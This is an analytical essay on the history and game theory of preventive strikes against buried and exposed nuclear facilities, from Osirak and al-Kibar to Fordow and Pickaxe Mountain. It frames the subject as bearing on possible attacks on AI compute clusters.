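# Hardened and exposed nuclear facilities: the record of preventive attack and its bearing on AI clusters

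## What counts as a hardened or an exposed facility, and what would show that hardening worked?

States have attacked one another's nuclear facilities since the Second World War, usually to stop or slow an enemy's progress towards a bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey that predates the recent strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear plants or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. The United States bombed Iran's uranium plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. India seriously considered attacking Pakistan's plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, as American officials did with North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994, but neither country went ahead.

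A government that expects such an attack can bury, scatter or hide its plants, and several governments have done so. The question here is whether this helped them. The same question now applies to AI clusters, which are large groups of AI chips, with their own power and cooling, that train or run AI models as one system. A state that fears falling behind in AI might come to see a rival's cluster much as Israel saw Osirak. To answer the question for either kind of facility, we first need to define what counts as protection and what it would mean for protection to work.

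### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs a core of material whose atoms split readily and keep a chain reaction going. Making that material is the hardest step in building a weapon, so the plants that make it are obvious targets for bombing. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, describes these plants as the principal "chokepoints" for controlling the spread of nuclear weapons.

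One route to a nuclear weapon uses enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 percent, and weapons usually use about 90 percent. Modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), even early machines need only 30 to 40 stages in series to reach weapons grade.

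The other route uses plutonium, which barely exists in nature. A reactor irradiates ordinary uranium-238 and turns part of it into plutonium-239. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

The two routes to a bomb need very different facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb is that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time makes about 10 kilograms a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU as a "significant quantity". *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* estimates that a plant making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year needs about 1,000 Pakistani-type machines, 200 kilowatts of power and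 500 square metres of floor, which is a little more than a basketball court. Each facility would make roughly one significant quantity a year, but the reactor gives off about 150 times as much heat as the centrifuge plant draws in electricity.

Reactors are hard to hide and awkward to bury because their heat has to be released, even from inside a cavern. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, list the reactor building, the cooling towers and the plume of warm discharge among the signs that satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant is much less conspicuous. Wood and colleagues put its typical power consumption at about 160 watts per square metre, which is comparable to a food services facility and too low for infrared cameras to single out. The building can look like an ordinary industrial shed, and so little gas leaks from the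 pipes that instruments more than a few kilometres away cannot detect it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, calls the detection of a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

Hidden centrifuge plants are difficult to detect, but they can still be found. Grape and colleagues point out that builders have to buy vacuum parts and corrosion-resistant materials, and these purchases leave a trail. People may also reveal a plant, as a dissident group did with Natanz in 2002.

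Grape and colleagues studied ten weapons programmes and found little sign that states choose centrifuges because they can hide or bury them. Foreign help mattered far more, especially from the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later passed the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq is a partial exception, since it turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor. Plant type complicates any comparison of buried and exposed sites. The two reactors that Israel destroyed stood in the open, while the plants that Iran buried hold centrifuges, so a difference in how the sites fared could come from the type of plant as easily as from the rock above it. Kahuta, a centrifuge plant above ground, and Yongbyon, a reactor complex in the open that nobody has bombed, are useful cases partly because they don't fit this pattern.

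### Four kinds of protection

*Hardening* here means making a facility physically harder to destroy, by burial, rock cover or reinforced concrete, although people often call any well-guarded site "hardened". *Dispersal* spreads a programme over several sites so that no single strike ends it. *Concealment* hides a facility's existence, location or purpose. *Air defence* uses guns, missiles and fighters to try to stop attackers before they can drop their bombs. Below, a protected facility is hardened, dispersed or both. An exposed facility stands above ground, where ordinary bombs can destroy it once an attacker finds it, and it still counts as exposed if it has strong air defences.

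The sites themselves show how far these things come apart.

- Osirak was neither hardened nor secret. France had supplied it and IAEA inspectors visited it. Whatever air defences Iraq had, they kept out neither the Iranian jets that damaged the reactor slightly in 1980 nor the Israeli ones that destroyed it the next year.
- Al-Kibar was concealed but exposed. Once Israel had found it, secrecy did nothing to stop the bombs.
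- Kahuta was exposed, and its secret was a different one. Pakistan did not try to hide its nuclear installations, Grape and colleagues write, only what it meant to do with them.
- Yongbyon's reactor stood in plain view, but North Korea also built an enrichment plant in secret, which outsiders first saw in 2010.
- North Korea's tunnels combine hardening with concealment, since outsiders can see an entrance without knowing what lies behind it.
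- Natanz is half and half, with a main enrichment plant underground and a pilot plant on the surface.
- Fordow is the plainest case of hardening. CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*, from a security research centre at Stanford University, gives its depth as 80 to 90 metres.
- Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres south of Natanz, is hardened and easy to find on a satellite photograph, but its contents are in dispute.

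The purpose of the Pickaxe site is secret. Iran announced it in 2020 as a place to assemble centrifuges. Israel believes that Iran has since moved advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there, according to Yeung (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*. Satellite pictures can neither confirm nor refute the report about centrifuges, according to an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited in Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat*. The purpose of a newer mountain site at Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, is also uncertain. The research institute that published images of the site calls its function unclear and does not rule out a nuclear one, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026).

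Dispersal is a property of a whole programme rather than a single building. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each had one main chokepoint, so Israel needed to destroy only one facility to delay either programme. For Iran, he lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to hit, including Natanz, Fordow and the uranium conversion centre at Isfahan.

Whether a facility counts as hardened depends on the attacker's bombs. The GBU-57, the 30,000-pound American bomb for deep targets, can penetrate up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) of earth or concrete, according to Pentagon briefings cited by CISAC. A much shallower tunnel would be enough against an air force without that bomb. An unchanged site can also become less hardened as bombs improve. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) describes a Pentagon agency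 hurrying to test munitions that may go deeper still.

### Preventive strikes and covert sabotage

A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. It differs from a pre-emptive strike, which is meant to stop an attack the rival is about to make, though politicians and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Many raids on nuclear plants were neither. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets, and the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann's count includes both raids, so it is not a count of preventive strikes alone.

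Covert sabotage is damage done secretly, by malware, explosives or insiders, without an open military attack. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that hit Natanz around 2010. Rock does not stop malware, and a site that has never been attacked from the air may still have been sabotaged. The last column of the table therefore covers only open attacks.

| Site | Country | Type | Protection | Open attack |
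|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | Iraq | Reactor | None beyond air defence; exposed | Yes: Iran 1980, Israel 1981 |
| Al-Kibar | Syria | Reactor, not yet running | Concealed; exposed | Yes: Israel 2007 |
| Kahuta | Pakistan | Centrifuge plant | Purpose concealed; exposed | No; India considered it in the 1980s |
| Yongbyon | North Korea | Reactor and reprocessing, later enrichment | Reactor exposed; enrichment at first concealed | No; the US considered it in 1994 |
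| Tunnel sites | North Korea | Underground, uses mostly unconfirmed | Hardened, dispersed, partly concealed | No |
| Natanz | Iran | Centrifuge plants | Main plant hardened, pilot plant exposed | Yes: 2025 |
| Fordow | Iran | Centrifuge plant | Hardened; at first concealed | Yes: 2025 |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Iran | Tunnel complex, use disputed | Hardened; purpose concealed | Not as of November 2026 |

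### What it would mean for protection to work

Burying a nuclear plant could have several effects, and any claim about those effects depends on what a rival would have done if the same plant had stood in the open.

The burial *deterred* an attack if a rival that was able and willing to strike an exposed site held back because of the protection. A rival that had no aircraft able to reach the site, did not want to strike, or held back because it feared a war was not deterred by the burial.

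Hardening *delayed* an attack if the strike came later than it would have against an exposed site, perhaps because the attacker first had to build a heavier bomb. Evidence that the date depended on something else, such as the collapse of negotiations, would count against this.

Hardening *blunted* an attack if the strike came but did less damage than it would have done otherwise. Sometimes this can be checked within a single site, such as Natanz, which has buried halls and surface buildings side by side. If a strike wrecks both equally, burial did not blunt it. The damage that counts is the time lost to the weapons programme, which can differ a good deal from the damage visible in photographs. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, but many of the facilities around it survived, including the small reprocessing laboratories, and Iraq went on to pursue the bomb by enrichment.

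Hardening *invited* an attack if it caused the strike or made it come sooner. A rival might decide to bomb a tunnel before the builders finish it, or might take the digging as proof of bad intentions. This claim fails if the attacker had decided to strike before the digging began, or if it would have bombed an exposed plant on the same day.

Protection may also have *made no difference*, if an unprotected facility would have been left alone just the same, or attacked at the same time with the same result. This is the sensible starting assumption unless there is good evidence for any of the other effects.

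Hardening can have more than one effect at the same site. Burial, for example, might delay an attack and then reduce the damage when it comes. Deterrence and delay are harder to tell apart, because they look the same before any attack.

### Why an unbombed site proves little

A facility's survival does not by itself show that its protection worked, because a state that could destroy it may decide not to for other reasons. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor. "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat," Bush wrote in his memoir, in a passage that Fuhrmann quotes. He declined because bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor alone. Had the Israelis shared Bush's view, the reactor would have survived even though it was fully exposed and already discovered.

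Fuhrmann's cases include several reasons for restraint other than hardening. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Washington judged that the military consequences of attacking China in the 1960s, and North Korea later, would be too severe. In 1994 a diplomatic bargain, the Agreed Framework, ended the Korean crisis for a time. Indian officials worried that the world would condemn India if it bombed Kahuta. Some Iraqi facilities survived the 1991 Gulf War because the Americans did not know that they existed or where they were. Concealment saved those facilities without deterring anyone, because deterrence requires a rival to know about the target.

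Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a current example of a hardened site that has not been attacked. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, says an attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside, fresh American stocks of bunker-busting bombs, and planning accurate to within metres. The need for precision comes from the site's depth, but the lack of proof comes from concealment, and more production could end the shortage of bombs. Diplomacy also affects the decision. On 28 July 2026 President Trump said that the United States would have to take out Pickaxe if there was no agreement, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump ijesztőt nyilatkozott az iráni háború kapcsán* (2026), a Hungarian news report. He has also boasted that the job would take ten minutes, which is poor evidence of what his planners think. Showing that hardening deterred an attack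 would require something like a record of those planners advising against the strike because the bombs would not reach the facility, and good reason to believe that they would have gone ahead if the plant had been on the surface.

Comparing buried sites with exposed ones can also mislead, because governments do not choose at random which plants to bury. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that his country built underground sites because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack. He has an interest in saying so, since he was arguing at the time that the IAEA had no right to demand inspections. But if he is even partly right, buried sites would disproportionately be ones that somebody already wanted to bomb. A simple count of attacks would then make burial look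 dangerous even if it helped, just as a count of deaths makes hospitals look dangerous. Better evidence comes from following one rival's reasoning about one site over the years, or from comparing two sites, one buried and one not, that the same rival could have struck on the same night.

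## Why might protecting a facility prevent an attack, and why might it bring one on?

A government that bombs a nuclear plant years before it could produce bomb material accepts immediate harm, such as retaliation and foreign anger, to avoid a threat that may never arrive. Political scientists have explained why a government that weighs these consequences might still attack. Their explanation also helps explain how burying the plant could either prevent the attack or bring it forward.

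### Why a rising state's promises fail

War harms both sides, so two rivals should in principle be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), attributes some failures to reach one to the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its rival that it will not use its new strength to demand more. But nobody can enforce the promise, and the state will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. The rival, which expects to decline, may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

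In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and with the higher probability p₂ from the next period on. The declining state would lose c by fighting, and it values a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. It attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side grows with the expected shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. The condition already assumes that the rising state offers everything in dispute today, but even this one-time offer may not make up for worse terms in every later period.

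Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 60 percent, that δ is 0.9 and that war costs the declining state 2. Everything in dispute, now and in the future, is then worth 10. Fighting now gives the declining state 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it instead takes the whole prize today and accepts poor terms afterwards, it gets only 2.8, so it fights.

The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept from a stronger rival, rather than a later attack. A government might therefore bomb a nuclear plant because it fears being bullied by a nuclear-armed neighbour, even if it thinks the neighbour would never use the bomb. The problem arises even though both states in the model know each other's aims perfectly. Fearon doubts that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power caused the war in 1914 by itself, though it made them more willing to risk war.

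Fearon also describes how a rising state can limit its own strength to give its rival less reason to attack. Leaving a nuclear plant exposed could serve this purpose. The rival can still destroy an exposed plant if the owner later uses it to make weapons, which makes the owner's promise of peaceful use more credible. If the plant is buried, the rival loses that assurance.

A similar problem arises over land of military value, such as the Golan Heights, Fearon's example. A state may refuse to give up a small piece because the other side could use it to demand more. In unpublished work that he summarises, Fearon finds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in military strength. If the two sides can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the bargain. A tunnel that puts a nuclear programme beyond the reach of bombs could cause such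 a jump. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's different commitment problems share one basic mechanism, which makes it reasonable to apply Fearon's finding about land to tunnels.

### Programmes that outsiders see only dimly

States in Fearon's model know when power will shift and by how much, but governments watching a nuclear programme do not. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, therefore treat the arrival of a new weapon as a matter of chance. They find that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Because governments in the model act on expectations, they may attack a rival that would never have got the weapon or ignore one that is about to get it. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States left the Soviet programme alone in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer to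 build a bomb than they did. They also find that an early war is more likely when states expect a later one, so a state's fear of being attacked can add to its fear of having to accept a bad peace.

Their later model deals with nuclear programmes directly. In Bas and Coe, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a state must clear technical hurdles before it has a bomb, and neither side can predict when it will clear them. The other state watches. Suppose first that the watcher knows the programme is at its last hurdle and that the two sides have no deal to stop it. Rearranged slightly, the condition for an attack is

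[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (p − pₙ − c₁ − c₂) > 1 − p + c₁

Here p is the watcher's chance of winning a war before its rival has the bomb, and pₙ is its lower chance afterwards. The programme succeeds in each period with probability λ. In this model, war costs the watcher c₁ and its rival c₂ in every period from then on, measured as shares of what is in dispute. The right side is what the watcher gives up today by fighting instead of pressing a still-weak rival for concessions. Because the right side is always positive, an attack makes sense only if the bomb would lower the watcher's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

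Suppose that the bomb would cut the watcher's chance of victory from 90 to 60 percent, that each side would lose 5 percent of the stakes by fighting, whoever wins, and that δ is 0.95. The watcher then attacks if the programme's chance of success exceeds about 4 percent per period. If each side would instead lose 15 percent, their combined losses equal the shift in power and the watcher never attacks.

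Usually the watcher does not know how far the programme has got. In Bas and Coe's model, it receives only occasional reports of the programme's stage. If it would attack a programme known to be at the last stage, it attacks either when a report shows that the programme has got there or after enough periods without a report.

When the watcher knows that its rival is still working on a bomb, continued silence can make it more suspicious. Suppose a programme has a 30 percent chance each year of clearing the first hurdle and a 10 percent chance of clearing the second. By Bas and Coe's formula, the watcher's estimate that the programme has cleared the first hurdle is 28 percent after one year of silence, 60 percent after three and 77 percent after five. If the yearly chance of clearing the second hurdle is 50 percent instead, the estimate levels off at about 43 percent, because a programme that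 had cleared the first would probably have produced a bomb by then.

Bas and Coe call some of the resulting wars "mistaken" because the attacker is right that its rival wants the bomb but wrong about how close the rival is to getting it. Concealment can therefore bring on an attack that accurate information would have delayed. But according to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, policies that slow a programme or improve monitoring may encourage proliferation. A state that expects more time or better warning may wait to attack, and its rival may get the bomb in the meantime.

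Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine doubt about whether a weapons programme exists. In their model, peace prevails when everyone can see a state's decision to invest in new weapons, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. When the decision may go undetected, a state is tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons only once they are finished. Its rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence. Hardening could threaten peace even when the investment is visible, because the threat of preventive war is weaker if a plant is already out of reach when outsiders find it.

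### A worked example

None of these models includes the protection a facility gets from being buried under rock. They also represent war as a contest that one side wins outright, whereas most attacks on nuclear plants aim to destroy a few buildings and gain time. A simpler calculation is more useful for comparing buried plants with exposed ones. The figures below are hypothetical.

Each year of delay to a rival that does seek the bomb counts here as one unit of benefit. An attack on its exposed plant has a 90 percent chance of causing a four-year delay, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units. An attack on the same plant under a mountain has a 50 percent chance of causing a two-year delay, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 unit. The attacker also faces lost aircraft, retaliation and diplomatic damage, and it strikes only if the benefit outweighs these harms.

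| Cost of the strike | Exposed plant | Hardened plant | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Attacked | Attacked | Does not deter, but cuts the expected delay from 3.6 years to 1.0 |
| 2 | Attacked | Left alone | Deters |
| 5 | Left alone | Left alone | None |

In the example, hardening deters an attack only if the cost of the strike lies between 1.0 and 3.6. Below that range the attacker bombs the hardened plant anyway, and above it the attacker would have left even an exposed plant alone. Hardening can deter without making the plant invulnerable. A strike on the hardened plant still has an even chance of doing damage, but an attacker facing a cost of 2 holds back because the expected damage is worth less than that.

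Hardening that deters a strike at first may only delay it. If the attacker builds a heavier bomb with an 80 percent chance of delaying the buried programme by three years, a strike on the buried plant becomes worth 2.4 units. An attacker that would lose 2 units by striking then goes ahead.

### When digging brings the strike forward

Now suppose the attacker is not certain that its rival wants the bomb, but puts the probability at 0.7 and will know for certain in a year. Striking would reduce its payoff by 2, and waiting has no other downside.

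If the attacker strikes the exposed plant now, it can expect to gain 0.7 × 3.6 − 2 = 0.52 units. If it waits and the plant stays exposed, it can expect 0.7 × (3.6 − 2) = 1.12 units, because it will strike only if the suspicion proves correct. It therefore waits, and gains 0.60 units more by avoiding a 30 percent chance of losing 2 units by bombing a harmless plant.

Now suppose that builders will finish burying the plant within the year. By the time the attacker learns whether its suspicion was right, a strike will be worth only 1.0 and will still cost 2, so it will not strike even if it was right. Waiting is therefore worth 0, while striking now is still worth 0.52, so the attacker strikes now. Its suspicion and the cost of a strike are unchanged, but it accepts a 30 percent chance that the target is harmless because the burial would deter it a year later.

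Protecting a facility might bring on an attack if an adversary expects that it will soon be unable to destroy the facility. This is the closing-window mechanism. In the early 2010s, Israeli officials made this argument about Fordow, warning that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop its programme.

When suspicion is 0.7, the planned burial brings on an immediate strike if striking costs the attacker less than 2.52 units. Below 1.0, the attacker would be willing to bomb the plant after it is buried, but does better by bombing it while it is still exposed. The burial prevents a strike only when the cost is between 2.52 and 3.6, where the attacker would otherwise have struck after confirming its suspicion. Hardening therefore protects a plant over a much narrower range of costs when a suspicious rival can see the digging and act before it ends.

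The attacker's decision depends just as much on how strongly it suspects its rival. With the cost at 2, an immediate strike is worthwhile only if the attacker puts the chance that its rival seeks the bomb above about 0.56. Otherwise it lets the builders finish. A government can therefore bury its plants more safely if it digs before anyone suspects it, or faster than its rival can react. It could also dig in secret, but Bas and Coe's results suggest that a long silence may raise suspicion.

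The strength of the attacker's bombs also affects the timing. If heavier bombs made a strike on the buried plant worth 3.0 units instead of 1.0, waiting would be worth 0.7 × (3.0 − 2) = 0.70, and the attacker would wait despite the digging. So a state with lighter bombs should lose the chance for an effective strike sooner than an ally with heavier ones, and the two may disagree about how urgent an attack is.

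Waiting can also hurt the attacker for reasons unrelated to burial, for example if a reactor is about to start up. If those other losses exceed 0.60 units, the attacker in the example strikes an exposed plant at once, whether or not anyone plans to bury it. A strike during construction therefore doesn't by itself show that the digging caused it.

### What the cases should show

The explanations predict different things about when attacks happen, what the attackers hit and what their leaders tell one another.

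| Explanation | Timing | Targets | What leaders say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening deters | No attack while the plant is out of reach; an attack may follow the arrival of a better bomb | Exposed plants, while comparable hardened ones survive | They would strike if the bombs could reach the plant |
| The window is closing | After the attacker notices the digging and before the plant is safe | The unfinished site, or an exposed plant whose equipment is about to move underground | They name a date after which a strike will fail |
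| Secrecy feeds suspicion | After a long silence, or after a report of sudden progress | Suspected plants, some of which prove less advanced than feared | They cannot afford to wait for proof |
| Hardening makes no difference | After failed talks, before a reactor start-up or during a wider war | The plants that matter most, buried or not | They discuss retaliation, allies and law, and hardly mention depth |

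The commitment problem underlies every attack meant to prevent a rival's future power, so evidence for it does not show that hardening mattered. We would expect leaders motivated by it to talk about what a nuclear-armed rival could demand or do in later years. Showing that burial affected the decision to attack requires more specific evidence, such as a deadline for attacking that changed with the construction schedule.

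Private records deserve more weight than speeches because leaders have reasons to misrepresent what they are willing to do. Fearon points out that a convincing threat can win concessions. In July 1914, German officials dismissed Russian warnings as bluster for this reason, although the warnings were true. A minister who announces that time is running out may believe it, but he may also want to persuade an ally to supply heavier bombs or the rival to stop digging.

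### What the example leaves out

The example lets the attacker only bomb or wait, but covert sabotage is a third option. If sabotage could still hurt the programme once it was underground, waiting would no longer be worth 0. The reason for an early strike disappears if sabotage against a real bomb-seeker's buried plant has a net value of more than about 0.74 units, which is less than nine months of delay. But sabotage may not reduce the danger overall. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of Bas and Coe's work, includes it among the policies that may backfire.

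Diplomacy is missing as well. In a separate paper on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that the two sides can reach a deal only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes the programme is close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer and keep building. Burying a facility might make a deal less likely by removing the threat of conflict, or more likely because a half-finished tunnel would be valuable to trade away.

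The example also counts only one strike, but an attacker can strike again. Fuhrmann records that the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and again in 1993 and 1998. Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* leaves limited attacks out of its model for simplicity, but notes that they may need repeating and that their appeal depends on how their cost compares with that of a decisive war. A repeat strike is harder if the owner rebuilds underground. In the example, the first strike gains 3.6 expected years for 2 units, while a second strike on a buried replacement would gain one expected year for the same 2 units. An attacker that foresees this may decide against even the first strike.

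Finally, the example assumes that the attacker knows what is inside the plant. If there is a one-in-four chance that the owner has moved the important equipment elsewhere, a strike on the exposed plant is worth 2.7 units instead of 3.6. Concealment and dispersal can therefore deter an attack as rock does, by lowering what the attacker expects to gain, but only if the attacker recognises its uncertainty. A planner who wrongly believes that everything is in one building will still count on 3.6 units and may order a strike that achieves little.

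## What happened when reactors built in the open were bombed?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Both reactors stood in the open and could not easily be replaced. The value of such a raid also depends on how long it delays the country's nuclear programme. Iraq spent the decade after the raid on a much larger secret programme, while Syria, as far as outsiders can tell, never tried again.

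### A French reactor outside Baghdad

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt Osiris research reactor and a smaller companion reactor. The two became known as Osirak and were built at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, described the French deal as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

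The reactor was poorly suited to that purpose because its fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, which leaves very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Iraqi engineers would have had to place extra uranium inside the core or pack it around the outside. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb would give about 25 kilograms of plutonium a year for a 70-megawatt reactor, but the rule suits reactors whose fuel is mostly uranium-238. Reiter collected several lower estimates. The table's last column shows how long production at each rate would take to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

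| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |

All four figures hold only if nobody noticed and stopped the work. The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would struggle to hide it from inspectors and French staff. The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, and estimated that producing enough material for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

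### How Israel decided to attack

Iran was the first to bomb Tuwaitha. Days after Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, Iranian Phantom jets attacked the site on their way home from another raid. According to a CIA report quoted by FlaglerLive, a Florida news site, the jets hit "only secondary buildings". Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the plant was unsafe for visitors. Some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

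By then Israel had spent years trying to stop the project by other means. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), a US Air Force study based partly on interviews with Israeli policymakers, lists about a dozen approaches to France alone. Israeli diplomats repeatedly asked France to supply Caramel, a fuel too weakly enriched for a bomb. France answered that Caramel was untested and that Iraq had not agreed to it.

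The Iraqi programme was also sabotaged. In April 1979 explosives damaged its reactor cores at a French plant before they could be shipped. In June 1980 an Egyptian engineer working for the programme was murdered in a Paris hotel. Suspicion fell on Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, though nobody has publicly proved who was responsible. The project continued despite these losses.

The Israeli cabinet considered a strike in October 1980. Prime Minister Menachem Begin favoured one but at first wanted more talks with the French and the Americans. Shortly afterwards, Ford writes, an Israeli ambassador told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the cabinet to approve an attack in principle. The ambassador's figure, which exceeds the IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, may have been badly wrong. Reiter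 puts the 1980 French shipment at about 12 kilograms, less than half the significant quantity.

American documents made public in 2021 strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had secretly contained Iraq's weapons ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Begin may not have known this. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981* notes that it is unclear whether anyone told Israel about the French measures. The American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, did tell Begin in December 1980 that Washington was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their help to Iraq, and warned him that an attack would set back peace in the Middle East.

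Israeli planners considered sending commandos, as Israel had done to free hostages at Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976. The raid would have required well over 200 people to travel more than 1,000 kilometres by helicopter and transport plane, and would have endangered the foreign scientists on the site. When the air force first studied a strike in 1977, its best aircraft for the job, the F-4 Phantom, could barely reach Baghdad. By 1981 it had American F-16s, which could make the trip without refuelling. The Israeli F-16s could not yet deliver precision weapons, but unguided bombs were good enough for a large building in the open.

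### The raid of June 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s took off with six F-15s as escorts. *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* (Eisenstadt, 2004) describes a mission of about 2,000 kilometres, almost all of it over hostile territory. The F-16s were so close to their maximum range that they had no fuel to spare for fighting off Jordanian, Saudi or Iraqi jets, but nobody challenged them. Each F-16 carried two 2,000-pound bombs, and the pilots destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes. Israel lost no aircraft. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

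A small force was enough because the reactor was exposed. Israel needed surprise and fuel to get to Baghdad, but once there its pilots could see the target and wreck it with ordinary bombs. If the reactor had been under tens of metres of rock, those bombs could not have reached it, and Israel would have had to choose between the commando plan, which its planners had already rejected, and more diplomacy and sabotage.

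The reactor's exposure also influenced when Israel attacked. Begin argued that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it was running, because bombing it later would spread radioactive material. CSIS's *The Fallout Factor in Targeting Iran’s Nuclear Program* quotes an American memo that describes the same Israeli wish "to avoid the radiation problem". Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but running a reactor creates far more dangerous fission products. Burying the reactor would probably have kept more of that material underground.

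The deadline was not absolute, however. American aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in 1991 even though an older Soviet-supplied reactor there had run for years. The deadline mattered to Begin because he was choosing to attack in peacetime, near a large city, and would have to defend that choice abroad.

Ford thinks domestic politics mattered more. In May 1981 Begin trailed the Labour leader, Shimon Peres, in polls for the 30 June election, and he believed Peres would not order the strike. This could explain why the raid came in June, but Begin had sought approval in principle eight months earlier, before the campaign reached that point. If he really thought the reactor threatened Israel's survival and Peres would leave it standing, the election was also his deadline for military action.

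After the raid, Begin declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates what people now call the Begin doctrine from this decision. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, presents the 2007 and 2025 attacks as applications of the same principle.

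### Al-Kibar

Syria tried to avoid an attack like the one on Iraq's reactor by hiding its own. With North Korean help, it built the plant at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates. The design resembled the reactor at Yongbyon, a type much better suited to making plutonium than Osirak. Builders covered the distinctive shape with plain outer walls and a roof, so from above it looked like an ordinary square building in a shallow valley. Pipes brought cooling water from the river, so the site needed no cooling tower that might reveal its purpose.

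Syria put no visible air defences around the building. Missile batteries and a fortified perimeter in empty desert would have shown any satellite analyst that the site was important. The disguise therefore left the reactor undefended once it was discovered.

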